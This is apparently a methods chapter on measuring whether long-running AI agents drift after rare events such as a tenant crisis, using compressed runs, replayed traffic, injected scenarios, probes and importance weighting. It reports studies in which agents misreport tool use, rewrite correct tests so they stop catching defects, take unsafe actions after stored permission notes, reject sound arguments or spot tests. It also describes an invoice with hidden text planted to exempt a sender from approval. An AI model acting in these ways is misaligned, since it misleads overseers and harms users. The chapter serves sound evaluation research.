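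A short record with no crises gives weak assurance. If a compressed run of 1,200 messages contains no crisis, the 95% upper limit on the rate is still 3/1,200, or 1 in 400, and at that rate the full deployment would be expected to contain 90 crises. A log of 60,000 messages with no crisis lowers the limit to 1 in 20,000, or 1.8 expected crises per deployment. To show with the same confidence that the expected number is below one, the association would need 108,000 messages without a crisis.

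All of these figures depend on events being independent, which real events often are not. A tenant in crisis usually writes more than once, and the association sends its eviction notices in batches. Anthropic reports that potentially disempowering patterns most often involved users who repeatedly sought guidance on emotionally charged decisions. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in their web crawl came from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites), and across all their sources 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. An agent may therefore encounter no injections if it never visits those hosts, or the same text hundreds of times if it works with a single affected site.

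Suppose the housing agent's crises come in groups of three messages from one tenant. An average of three crisis messages per deployment is then an average of one group, and the chance of seeing at least one crisis message falls from 95% to 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The rule of three now limits the rate of groups to 3/n, so the rate of messages could be as high as 9/n.

What a compressed run catches then depends on how the researchers shortened the deployment. If the run covers six consecutive days, it will include a given group whole or not at all, and its chance of containing a crisis drops from 9.5% to about 3%. If the researchers draw one task in thirty at random, the chance barely changes, but a run that catches a crisis will almost always include just one of its three messages. The agent could then see the tenant's second message without the first, which does not happen in the real deployment.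 Researchers should therefore count and sample whole episodes.

### Count, share and spacing

The obvious remedy for the rare events that short runs miss is to add them back, but this forces a choice between keeping their number and keeping their share of the tasks. The number of events equals their share multiplied by the length of the run, so a run thirty times shorter can't keep both.

| | Tasks | Crises | Share of tasks | Average spacing |
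|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 36,000 | 3 | 1 in 12,000 | 12,000 tasks |
| Compressed, same share | 1,200 | 0.1 | 1 in 12,000 | 12,000 tasks, ten times the run |
| Compressed, same count | 1,200 | 3 | 1 in 400 | 400 tasks |

Whether a compressed run should preserve the number of crises or their share of tasks depends on how the agent changes. If a single crisis can permanently reorder its priorities, as in value systematization, the number matters most. If each crisis has a 20% chance of doing this, the chance over three crises is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, however many ordinary tasks lie between them. The change would appear in only 2% of compressed runs that kept the natural share of crises, and researchers would conclude that the agent was stable.

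The share matters if the agent learns from proportions, like the coding assistant that gives way to objections because most turn out to be legitimate. Suppose the housing agent writes itself a weekly digest of what tenants usually need. At 200 tasks a day, each digest covers 1,400 tasks, so in real use only about one week in nine would include a crisis, and that week's digest might well omit it. In a run with the count restored, the only digest would cover three crises. The agent might conclude that distressed tenants are a normal part of the job and change how it treats everyone, which it would not do in deployment.

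If the effect of a crisis wears off, the spacing between crises matters. An agent that is unusually cautious for 200 tasks after each crisis would be cautious for 600 of the 36,000 tasks in the full deployment, or 1.7% of the time, but for half of the compressed run. If recovery took 1,000 tasks, every crisis after the first in the compressed run would occur before the agent had recovered from the previous one, which would rarely happen in deployment. Similarly, a memory that keeps only the last 500 tasks would contain a crisis about 4% of the time in deployment. In the compressed run, with a crisis every 400 tasks, it would always contain one after the first crisis.

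Even if a compressed run has as many crises as the real deployment, fewer tasks follow each one. A crisis a quarter of the way through the real deployment is followed by 27,000 tasks, while one a quarter of the way through the compressed run is followed by 900. If the agent rereads its note about the crisis before every task, it rereads the note a thirtieth as many times in the compressed run. The researchers can check whether the gap from the matched run is still widening when the compressed run ends. If it is, the compressed run understates the effect.

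When researchers suspect that single events have lasting effects, the best compromise is usually to place one crisis early in each run. This leaves about a thousand ordinary tasks in which the agent might recover, with no second crisis to complicate the result. If one crisis permanently changes the agent in a fifth of such runs, three crises would do so in 49% of runs (1 − 0.8³), provided that the second and third have the same effect as the first. Weighting the runs can correct for crises being too common, but it cannot restore the thousands of ordinary tasks that would have separated them.

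### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is the largest published attempt to predict a model's behavior in deployment from a sample of real use. Its method, Deployment Simulation, takes its inputs from real users, so rare messages appear as often as they did in actual use. This also avoids the problem of simulated users who are too polite.

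In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sample conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model, following fixed instructions, grades each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of that fault's rate. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

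The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 it would give 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were much larger. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

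For faults whose rate changed by at least half between releases, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 of 13. Overall, though, Deployment Simulation did about as well as assuming that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better, mostly because many rates had barely changed. Where rates changed by at least half, it beat the assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

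To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic. Because the replay used the same user messages as the live product, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live environment, GPT-5.4's worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so a sample of past messages can predict future use quite well, at least between similar models.

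Sample size limits how rare an event a run can measure. OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and that a run of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. The expected number of such failures in that run is 0.1, the same as the expected number of crises in the compressed run.

A new fault must be more frequent for an audit to discover it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new faults at once. With about 700,000 samples, this gave a threshold of roughly 1 in 35,000. The rule of three, which needs only one appearance of one kind of event, would give 1 in 233,000 for the same sample. The crises in the housing example would be frequent enough to detect even at the higher threshold.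 If one conversation in 12,000 contained a crisis, 1.3 million conversations would contain about 108. A developer with that much traffic would have enough crises to replay, but a housing association would not.

Outsiders can use public data instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent traffic.

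Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because an agent acts on files and services that have since changed, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that researchers want to forecast. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Then they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The judge and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might notice flaws that this one missed.

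When asked whether a transcript came from a test, GPT-5.2 also classified replays as tests about as often as real conversations (5.12% versus 5.38%). It classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, apparently because of obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions. In a compressed run, an agent that recognises an invented crisis as a test may handle it differently from a real one.

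Deployment Simulation can't show drift, however, because each replay ends after one reply. In the notation p(· | z, x), it samples a huge variety of inputs x, but the internal state z contains only the earlier part of the conversation being replayed, most of it written by or for an older model. The new model never acts on the consequences of its own reply, and it writes nothing to persistent memory, so each replay starts fresh. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates. It is therefore reasonable to keep the method simple when estimating rates of misbehaviour in chat, but a few extra turns would not reveal a change that takes weeks of stored notes to develop. For the housing agent, replays could supply realistic crisis messages and their base rate, but the researchers would still have to run the agent forward from each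 message.

### Extrapolating from the worst of a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate rates too low for a test to observe directly, without collecting more data. A test prompt can give more information than a single pass or fail, because even a prompt that the model almost always refuses has some small chance of eliciting the behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts where this probability is highest. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

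The researchers estimate the elicitation probability p for each of a few hundred prompts and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a, when ψ is high. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. Among n prompts, the highest score should be near the point where S = 1/n, so they predict a highest score of −(ln n + b)/a and convert it back to a probability.

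Under this formula, the highest elicitation probability can rise quickly as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the fitted slope is −4. The predicted probability for the worst of 100,000 prompts is then about 11%. A test that tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly show no failures, but a real deployment would be likely to produce one.

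Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that seek instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Of the forecasts for the single worst prompt, made over a range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was under 0.02.

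The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This difference matters because underestimates are the more dangerous error. But each line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual prompt can tilt it, and the largest extrapolation tested covered three orders of magnitude.

For the housing agent, the main limitation is that the method forecasts rare outputs from a model that doesn't change. It also assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and the paper does not study what happens when they don't. If 1,200 sampled tasks include no crisis, the ten highest scores will come from ordinary requests about rent and repairs. The fitted line then predicts how badly the agent might handle the strangest request in a much larger set of ordinary ones. A message from a suicidal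 tenant may not lie on that line. Even a perfect forecast of the agent's reply would leave out what the agent writes in its notes afterwards.

The method could still help researchers measure an effect once they have produced one. They could compare copies of the agent from before and after a crisis, as in the earlier invoice test, but give both copies a few hundred different requests and extrapolate the tail for each. If the extrapolation gives the later copy a much higher chance of approving a fraudulent invoice at least once in the next 30,000 tasks, the agent has become less safe, even if neither copy approved one during the test.

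## Putting rare events into a run

Scenario injection means placing a prepared event into a run at a chosen point. Software engineers have long tested systems this way, by breaking a component on purpose and watching how the rest responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between cooperating agents, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study by waiting for them to occur in a live system. All three problems apply to a scenario involving a suicidal tenant.

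Injecting an event shows how it affects an agent but not how often it happens, so researchers still need the base rate.

### Where the events come from

The best source is a real incident. The housing association's old inbox contains five crisis threads, which researchers can replay after changing the names and restoring the tenancy records to how they were on the night of each crisis. They have to cut each thread before the housing officer's reply, because everything the tenant wrote afterwards was a response to that officer. The language is authentic, but with only five messages, a result may depend on the quirks of the people who wrote them.

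Researchers can create more triggering events by editing ordinary logs. They might take a thread about rent arrears and add a paragraph in which the tenant writes that he sees no reason to go on living. The original thread is then the control. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) used this method to test whether an agent behaves more harmfully when it knows about a user's mental health condition, with user contexts that differed only in the disclosure. *AgentPerturb* (2026) similarly tests general robustness by introducing an omission, a distraction or an error into one of an agent's four sources of information and leaving the other three unchanged.

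Public collections of chatbot conversations such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are an obvious source of hostile messages. But *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out that standard classifiers measure whether text is toxic, not whether the user is directing it at the assistant. They would also flag a user who pastes in an abusive letter and asks for help with a reply, so a person has to read the flagged messages.

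Experts can write events that don't appear in any log, and a helpline worker can also describe a competent reply. Their time is expensive, so it makes sense to ask them for a few events and then vary the wording. In *The Memory Trap*, a study of how agents misapply what they remember, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) combined 20 small coding tasks with six ways of telling the agent to stop asking for confirmation, which gave 120 versions for each model.

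Language models write events easily but tend to make them end well. In early trials, Gong and colleagues found that simulated people chose actions with good outcomes even when the prompt asked for setbacks, and a separate model that chose between possible outcomes also tended to pick good ones. They reduced the bias by generating several versions, from good to bad, and drawing one at random. A model asked for a suicidal tenant may likewise produce one who thanks the agent and calls the helpline. Researchers should therefore decide how the event goes and use the model only for the wording.

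### Specifying an event

An event's specification should be complete enough for another team to run the same event. It should cover what happens, what is at stake, what the agent can do, how the event ends and what it may leave in memory.

| | Crisis | Hostile encounter |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | At 02:10 a tenant answers an eviction notice and writes that he sees no reason to go on living | A known contractor sends an invoice for £480 with a line of white text telling the agent to record that this sender's invoices need no approval |
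| Stakes | A life, while the agent's instructions cover only rent and repairs | £480 now, and every later invoice from the same sender |
| Possible responses | Give a helpline number, wake the duty officer, discuss only the arrears, promise to cancel the eviction | Ignore the text, report it, pay, save the note |
| Ending | After three messages the tenant stops writing; at 08:30 an officer reports that he is safe | The agent pays the invoice or passes it to a person; nobody mentions the hidden text |
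| Possible traces | The exchange, the agent's own note, an entry in the tenancy file | A note about the contractor, a payment record |

The last row lists only possible traces because the agent chooses what to write. Researchers should save the memory before and after the event and compare the two copies.

Each possible response needs a continuation. If the agent asks for a phone number, for example, the tenant has to give one or refuse. A language model could improvise the reply, but *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a year of running online shops, explains two problems with letting a model play suppliers freely. The model's prices would change from run to run, and a persuasive agent could talk it into selling below its own minimum. The benchmark instead uses fixed rules for every price and acceptance and has a model put the decisions into words. The same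 split works for the tenant, with a rule determining that he gives his number if asked and a model writing the sentence.

An agent may never encounter an event placed in its inbox. If it reads only the invoice total, for example, it won't see the white text. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of what fault-injection tests can prove, counts a run as triggered only when the false information has reached the agent. *When Tools Fail* (2026) makes triggering more reliable by attaching a fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so the agent encounters it whichever valid route it takes.

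Researchers should report in how many runs the agent met the event, but keep the other runs in the main comparison. Agents that skip attachments may also be careless in other ways. If researchers drop those runs, they compare a selected group of agents that met the event with an unselected group that did not.

The specification must also include how the event reaches the agent. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave 13 open models the same error messages in different positions in the conversation. Reruns reproduced every token exactly, so a difference in the next action could come only from the delivery. Some Llama models stopped working on the task when the researchers removed the failed attempt from the conversation, but not when they kept it and described the failure in a new user message. A crisis sent as a direct message may therefore affect an agent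 differently from the same words in an email that it opens with a tool.

### Placement

In the housing example, researchers could inject the single early crisis at task 200 of 1,200.

The disadvantage of an early event is that the agent's memory is nearly empty when it happens. In the full deployment, crises come at random times, after an average of 18,000 tasks. A note written at task 200 competes with far fewer others. Researchers can load the agent with notes from an earlier period before the run begins, or place the crisis at task 800 in some runs to check whether position matters.

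If runs can end early, only some of them reach a late event. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) introduced EnterpriseArena, in which an agent manages a company's money for 132 months. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) lists EnterpriseArena's three crises: a mild contraction in month 32, a severe recession in month 59 and a freeze in the supply of money in month 112. Only 16% of the runs in the original study survived to the end. The agents that reach month 112 have already survived two crises, so their behaviour there doesn't show how the last crisis would affect a typical agent.

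The event should be followed by more ordinary tasks than any cycle in the agent's memory covers. If the memory keeps the last 500 tasks, a probe 300 tasks after the crisis can't show whether the effect outlasts the record of it. A weekly digest covers 1,400 tasks, which is more than the whole run, but researchers can trigger it early. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to agents that forecast them, does something similar by making each agent update its notes before the next simulated day. However, the crisis takes up twice as large a share of a 700-task digest as it would of a 1,400-task one.

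One triggering event per run is the cleanest choice, but researchers can test whether repetition matters by varying the number of events per run across separate groups of runs. Liang and colleagues did this with software tests. Agents first updated outdated tests, which was the right repair. They then faced correct tests that had caught a real defect, often a security flaw, and failed if they rewrote one so that it no longer caught the defect. After one earlier session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 52% of cases, compared with 11% without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 54%, compared with 3%. Claude Opus 4.7 failed in 70% after five sessions, compared with 12% without memory.

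The last choice is whether anyone corrects the agent. Suppose an accounts officer tells it the next day that no sender is exempt from approval. The correction may come before or after the contractor's next invoice, and it may delete the false note or only add a second one. Timing is easy to get wrong. In 44 of He and colleagues' runs, the agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared, but in only 17 of those did the evidence arrive before the agent first used the affected fact. Deletion matters because Tallam found that undoing a change but keeping the memory can leave much of the change's effect. Corrected and uncorrected events therefore need separate groups of runs.

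### Comparison runs

To attribute a change to the crisis, researchers need four kinds of comparison run, all using the same ordinary tasks in the same order.

| Run | At task 200 | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The crisis | |
| No event | An ordinary request | The total effect of the crisis |
| Neutral event | A message of equal length about a parking permit, also at 02:10 | Whether the content mattered or only the length and timing |
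| Retest | The same ordinary request as in the no-event run | How far two identical runs differ by chance |
| Event, memory off | The crisis, with nothing saved | How much of the effect depends on memory |

The neutral event is necessary because any long exchange adds text to the agent's memory, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that routine text alone can make an agent less careful. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) used a similar control, comparing no memory, neutral memory and biased memory in matched trials and counting how often the settings in an agent's tool calls changed for the worse. The neutral version of the invoice could include a line of white text containing only a page number, which would show whether hidden text disturbs the agent regardless of its content.

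The retest matters most when a study has few runs. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated societies of agents for 15 days, each with a different model or mix of models. The societies had identical roles and starting conditions, but their outcomes ranged from stable government to total collapse. Because each condition had only one society, nobody can tell how much two societies running the same model would have differed, especially as the agents also received live news and weather.

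In the memory-off run, researchers should stop the agent from saving anything during the crisis and then turn memory back on. If they left it off for all 1,200 tasks, the agent would also lose its notes on ordinary work, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the crisis.

Once the session in this run ends, an agent with fixed weights and no trace of the event receives exactly the same input as one that never encountered it, so any later difference must be sampling noise. Tallam noticed this in a related design. During the session, the run shows the agent's immediate reaction, and afterwards it serves as a check for leaks. If the agent still behaves differently 500 tasks later, the event must have left a trace outside the agent's notes, perhaps in the tenancy file.

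An agent's immediate reaction to an event can be large even if the agent writes nothing about it. Wang and colleagues tested personas that read about a life event without writing a reflection on it. For three of the eight models, trait scores moved slightly more without the reflection than with it. A shift just after a crisis is therefore weak evidence that the agent has stored anything.

### Probes before and after

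Probes on copies of the agent, like the memory snapshots of Al-Tawaha and colleagues, show whether a change lasts. For a crisis at task 200, researchers could probe just before it and then 1, 50, 250, 500 and 1,000 tasks after it. The probe just after the event should be run twice, once in the same session, where the crisis is still in the agent's context, and once in a fresh session, where the agent can know about it only from memory.

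The probes should include a situation like the event (another tenant in distress), a related one (an angry tenant who wants a fee waived) and some unrelated ones (a request for another tenant's address). They should require the agent to make decisions, since Wang and colleagues found that questionnaire scores barely predicted choices.

They should also look for changes in both directions. Liang and colleagues gave agents messages from users harmed by careless praise, such as a student who failed an exam. The agents saved notes about being rigorous, then began to find faults that weren't there. Claude Opus 4.7 criticised about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory. After a crisis, a housing agent might waive required checks for anyone who seems upset, or it might wake the duty officer over every night-time complaint.

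Reading the agent's notes cannot replace probing. Liang and colleagues rated 93% of 599 notes about permission as broader than what the user had said, but these ratings did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely.

In one probe, an agent fails if it waives a required identity check for a distressed caller. The invented numbers below show how often it fails under three patterns of change.

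| Pattern | Before | 1 task after | 50 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing reaction | 5% | 30% | 18% | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Lasting change | 5% | 30% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Growing change | 5% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% |

A single probe just after the event can't distinguish a passing reaction from a lasting change, and would almost entirely miss a change that grows over time. If the only probe comes at the end, it can't show whether a change is stable or still growing. Researchers should compare each figure with the one from the no-event run at the same task.

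Once a change has lasted, researchers can look for the record that causes it. *DriftGuard* does this by comparing an original trajectory with a counterfactual one and checking whether the agent picks different tools, gives them different arguments or takes different steps. For the housing agent, researchers could delete the note about the crisis from a copy and repeat the probe. If failures fall from 20% to 5%, the note was responsible. If they stay at 20%, the lesson has spread to other notes, and deleting the original won't undo it.

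### How many runs

Suppose the agent fails the identity-check probe in 5% of no-event runs, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 20%. If each run supplies one answer, the number of runs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.20, n = 7.84 × 0.2075 / 0.0225 = 72.3, so each group needs 73 runs. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for small counts, raises this to about 88.

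Without injection, the researchers would need about 770 runs to get 73 with a crisis. Many studies use fewer than 73 runs per condition. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), which corrupted two bits of a model's weights at random, used 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 corrupted runs per task, but it could combine 218 tasks. A drift study with one main probe and 25 runs in each group would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20%.

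The benefit of asking the probe ten times in each run, on ten copies of the agent, depends on how the crisis changes the agent. If the crisis makes every agent slightly worse, so that each fails 20% of the time, about 8 runs per group are enough. If it instead leaves most agents unchanged and makes 16% of them fail every time, the average failure rate is the same, but detecting the change takes about 45 runs per group, because ten answers from a transformed agent give little more information than one. Value systematization would probably look like the second case, so researchers should plan for 45 runs per group. Repeated answers also show which kind of change occurred, which a single answer per run cannot.

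Researchers should also choose the main probe before they see any results, just as Woo and colleagues fixed their plans before collecting data. With 40 probes and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, two on average will seem to show an effect by chance.

Five groups of 73 runs come to 438,000 tasks, twelve times the full deployment. The groups can share their first 199 tasks if researchers copy the agent just before the event, but this cuts the total by only about 13%. A short pilot saves more. Researchers can run the agent through the crisis, then compare its memory and the association's files with those from the neutral run. If the crisis leaves no trace in any pilot run, long runs are unlikely to show an effect in an agent with fixed weights. The pilot should not rely on probes alone, because a growing change starts too small for them to detect.

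### What injected events have done to agents

Most injection studies break an agent's tools and score how well it completes its current task. *AgentCheck* (2026) changed tool responses in twelve ways and tested five agent configurations. They passed about nine in ten tests with tool-execution or security faults but fewer than half of those with poor data, probably because bad data looks like a normal response. Woo and colleagues report that first-attempt success falls by up to 50 percentage points on AgentChaos, a benchmark that corrupts the language model's own responses.

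Larger models are not necessarily safer. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injected wrong content, delays and malformed responses into the standard interface between models and tools. Its subtitle gives the conclusion, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". These results concern robustness during a fault, whereas a drift study would need to keep each agent running afterwards.

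Long business simulations, which began with the vending-machine business in Vending-Bench, do keep the agent running. In E-Commerce Bench, the agent trades for 365 days through ten market events on fixed dates, and 152 of its 576 potential suppliers are fraudulent. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models, turning ¥100,000 into ¥1.43 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Across 8,647 repeat orders from honest suppliers, 16 of the 18 showed no clear sign of negotiating better prices as the year went on.

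*YC-Bench* (2026) simulates a year at a startup and lets the agent see only its last 20 turns. Agents that fail to write down which clients are hostile repeat costly mistakes. So agents learn too little from many events, which is evidence against the idea that a single bad encounter usually transforms an agent. But these simulations measure money and competence. Every run also has the same calendar of events, so the results can be used to compare how models cope, but not to determine how an agent would have behaved without a given event.

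Emergence World could in principle supply that comparison. Akkil and colleagues describe how the platform can stage phishing attacks, sudden shortages or a rogue agent, but their 15-day study varied only the models.

The Memory Trap comes closest to testing whether a single event has lasting effects. In one experiment, a user described a painful event, such as losing a job or a pet, and asked for kindness instead of advice. The agent could save a note, which the researchers loaded into new sessions where the agent judged unrelated work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged more leniently with the note than without memory. It missed errors in 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%. When a user offered two poems and claimed to have written the weaker one, it preferred that poem 55% of the time, up from 21%.

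Notes about permission had stronger effects. After users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, up from less than 1%. Raw transcripts of the same conversations had smaller effects in most comparisons, which means that much of the harm came from how the agent summarised them.

These experiments gave the agent the note directly, with no ordinary tasks in between. They show that one experience can change an agent's decisions in a later session, but they don't test whether the change would last through a thousand ordinary tasks. That depends on the design of the agent's memory, though an agent that has to search its notes may still be affected. Memory-Induced Tool-Drift found that tool calls still shifted when only a small fraction of retrieved memories was biased.

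### Unrealistic events

An agent that recognises an event as a test may save a note about being tested instead of one about the tenant, which could hide a lasting change that the real event would cause.

Some signs are visible before the run, such as the politeness and happy endings typical of model-written text. An event may also clash with the agent's records, for instance because the tenant has no tenancy file or the eviction notice he mentions does not exist. Familiar details are a risk too, so Fan and colleagues gave the promotions in their simulation fictional names. A model that recognised China's largest shopping festival could have set prices from memory. Software can also leave clues. The tool for injecting interface faults tags each injected response with a header, which is good practice as long as the tag is logged for the researchers and hidden from the agent.

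The most direct screen is a blind comparison, as in Deployment Simulation, but with a person as the judge. A housing officer reads 40 pairs of messages and picks the real one in each. Someone guessing would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time, so a score that high means the invented messages have a recognisable flaw. An association with five real crises doesn't have enough for 40 pairs. It can test its method of writing messages on ordinary ones, of which it has thousands, and ask a helpline worker to read the crisis messages individually.

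Some artificiality will remain, so the neutral event should come from the same source as the crisis. If the same model wrote both, an agent that reacts to its style will do so in both runs, and the difference between the runs will mostly reflect the events' content. Running each event in at least two wordings is a further check, because an effect that appears with only one wording is probably due to the phrasing.

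After the runs, researchers should search the agent's reasoning and notes for remarks about tests or simulations. They should report the results with and without the runs that contain such remarks, since agents that voice suspicion may differ from the rest. An agent can also suspect a test without writing it down, so finding no such remarks does not prove the event was convincing.

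## Raising event rates and correcting for it afterwards

Suppose researchers put the contractor's hostile invoice into every run and a fifth of the agents change permanently. A smaller share of deployed agents would change this way, since most deployments never receive such an invoice. If every run contains exactly one event, researchers can correct for this by multiplying the result by the base rate. If events arrive at random, at raised rates, researchers need importance sampling, which weights each run by how likely it is at the real rates relative to the raised ones.

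### Weighting a biased sample

A survey is the simplest case. Suppose 1% of the housing association's tenants face eviction, and the association wants to know what share of all tenants complained this year. A random sample of 100 would include about one tenant facing eviction, so the association samples 50 of them and 50 other tenants. Twenty of the tenants facing eviction and one of the others complained. The raw figure of 21% is too high because half of the sample comes from a group that makes up 1% of tenants. To correct it, the association weights each tenant by their group's share of all tenants divided by its share of the sample. The weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for each tenant facing eviction and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for each of the others. The weighted share is (20 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98)/100, or about 2.4%.

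In general, let p(x) be the real probability of case x, let q(x) be the probability with which researchers sample it, and let f(x) be 1 if the outcome of interest occurs and 0 otherwise. Then

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The left side is the real probability of the outcome. The right side is the average, over cases sampled from q, of f(x) times the weight p(x)/q(x). The weighted average is therefore correct on average for any q that gives some chance to every case in which the outcome can occur. Its precision depends heavily on q. The ideal q would select only cases in which the outcome occurs, in their real proportions. Every weight would then equal the real probability of the outcome, so one draw would be enough. But constructing this q would require already knowing that probability.

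The method is a standard tool of rare-event simulation, which studies failures too rare to wait for. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the number of plain simulations needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the probability of the failure.

Vehicle testing offers an example of the full procedure. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) estimated how often an automated car would get into trouble when a human driver cut in front of it. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, so ordinary driving rarely produces dangerous situations. The researchers modelled cut-ins from 403,581 lane changes recorded over more than two million miles, simulated traffic with more frequent and more dangerous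 cut-ins, and weighted the results back to normal traffic. This sped up the evaluation by almost four orders of magnitude.

Each simulated cut-in is a separate short encounter, so the researchers can weight it on its own, but an agent with memory carries the consequences of one task into the next.

### The weight of a whole run

Suppose an event occurs 0.03 times per deployment on average, so about 3% of deployments have one, and each event has a 20% chance of permanently changing the agent. About 0.6% of deployed agents will then change. Researchers raise the average to one event per laboratory run, and 18% of the agents change (1 − e^(−0.2)). They detect the change with a probe task at the end of the run. If they weight each task separately, the probe gets a weight of 1, because that task is equally likely in the laboratory and in deployment, and they would report 18%, which is 30 times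 too high. The probe's result depends on an event hundreds of tasks earlier, so the weight has to account for everything that could have shaped the agent's memory.

A run's probability is the product, over its tasks, of the probability that each input arrives and the probability that the agent responds as it did, given its memory. The laboratory changes only the input probabilities. The run weight is the run's probability at real rates divided by its probability at laboratory rates. The agent is the same in both settings, so its response probabilities cancel and the weight depends only on the events.

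If the number of events k follows a Poisson distribution with mean m₀ in deployment and m₁ in the laboratory, the two probabilities are

P₀(k) = e^(−m₀) m₀^k / k!  and  P₁(k) = e^(−m₁) m₁^k / k!

The factor k! cancels in the division, which leaves

w(k) = (m₀/m₁)^k × e^(m₁ − m₀)

With m₀ = 0.03 and m₁ = 1, the weights are as follows.

| Events in the run | Share of laboratory runs | Weight | Share of real deployments |
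|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 2.64 | 97.0% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.079 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 0.0024 | 0.04% |
| 3 or more | 8.0% | below 0.0001 | below 0.001% |

The fourth column is the second multiplied by the third. To estimate the fraction of deployed agents that will change, researchers add up the weights of the runs in which the agent changed and divide by the total number of runs.

A probe in the middle of a run cannot reflect later events, so its weight should count only the events up to that point and use the means for that part of the run, which are 0.015 and 0.5 for a probe halfway through.

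The formula corrects only for how often events happen. If the laboratory's crises are harsher than real ones, the weights don't correct the difference, and nobody can calculate how likely a real tenant would be to write a particular invented message. The formula also assumes that events fall at random points in both settings. Runs that always place the crisis at task 200 give no information about a crisis at task 800, however researchers weight them.

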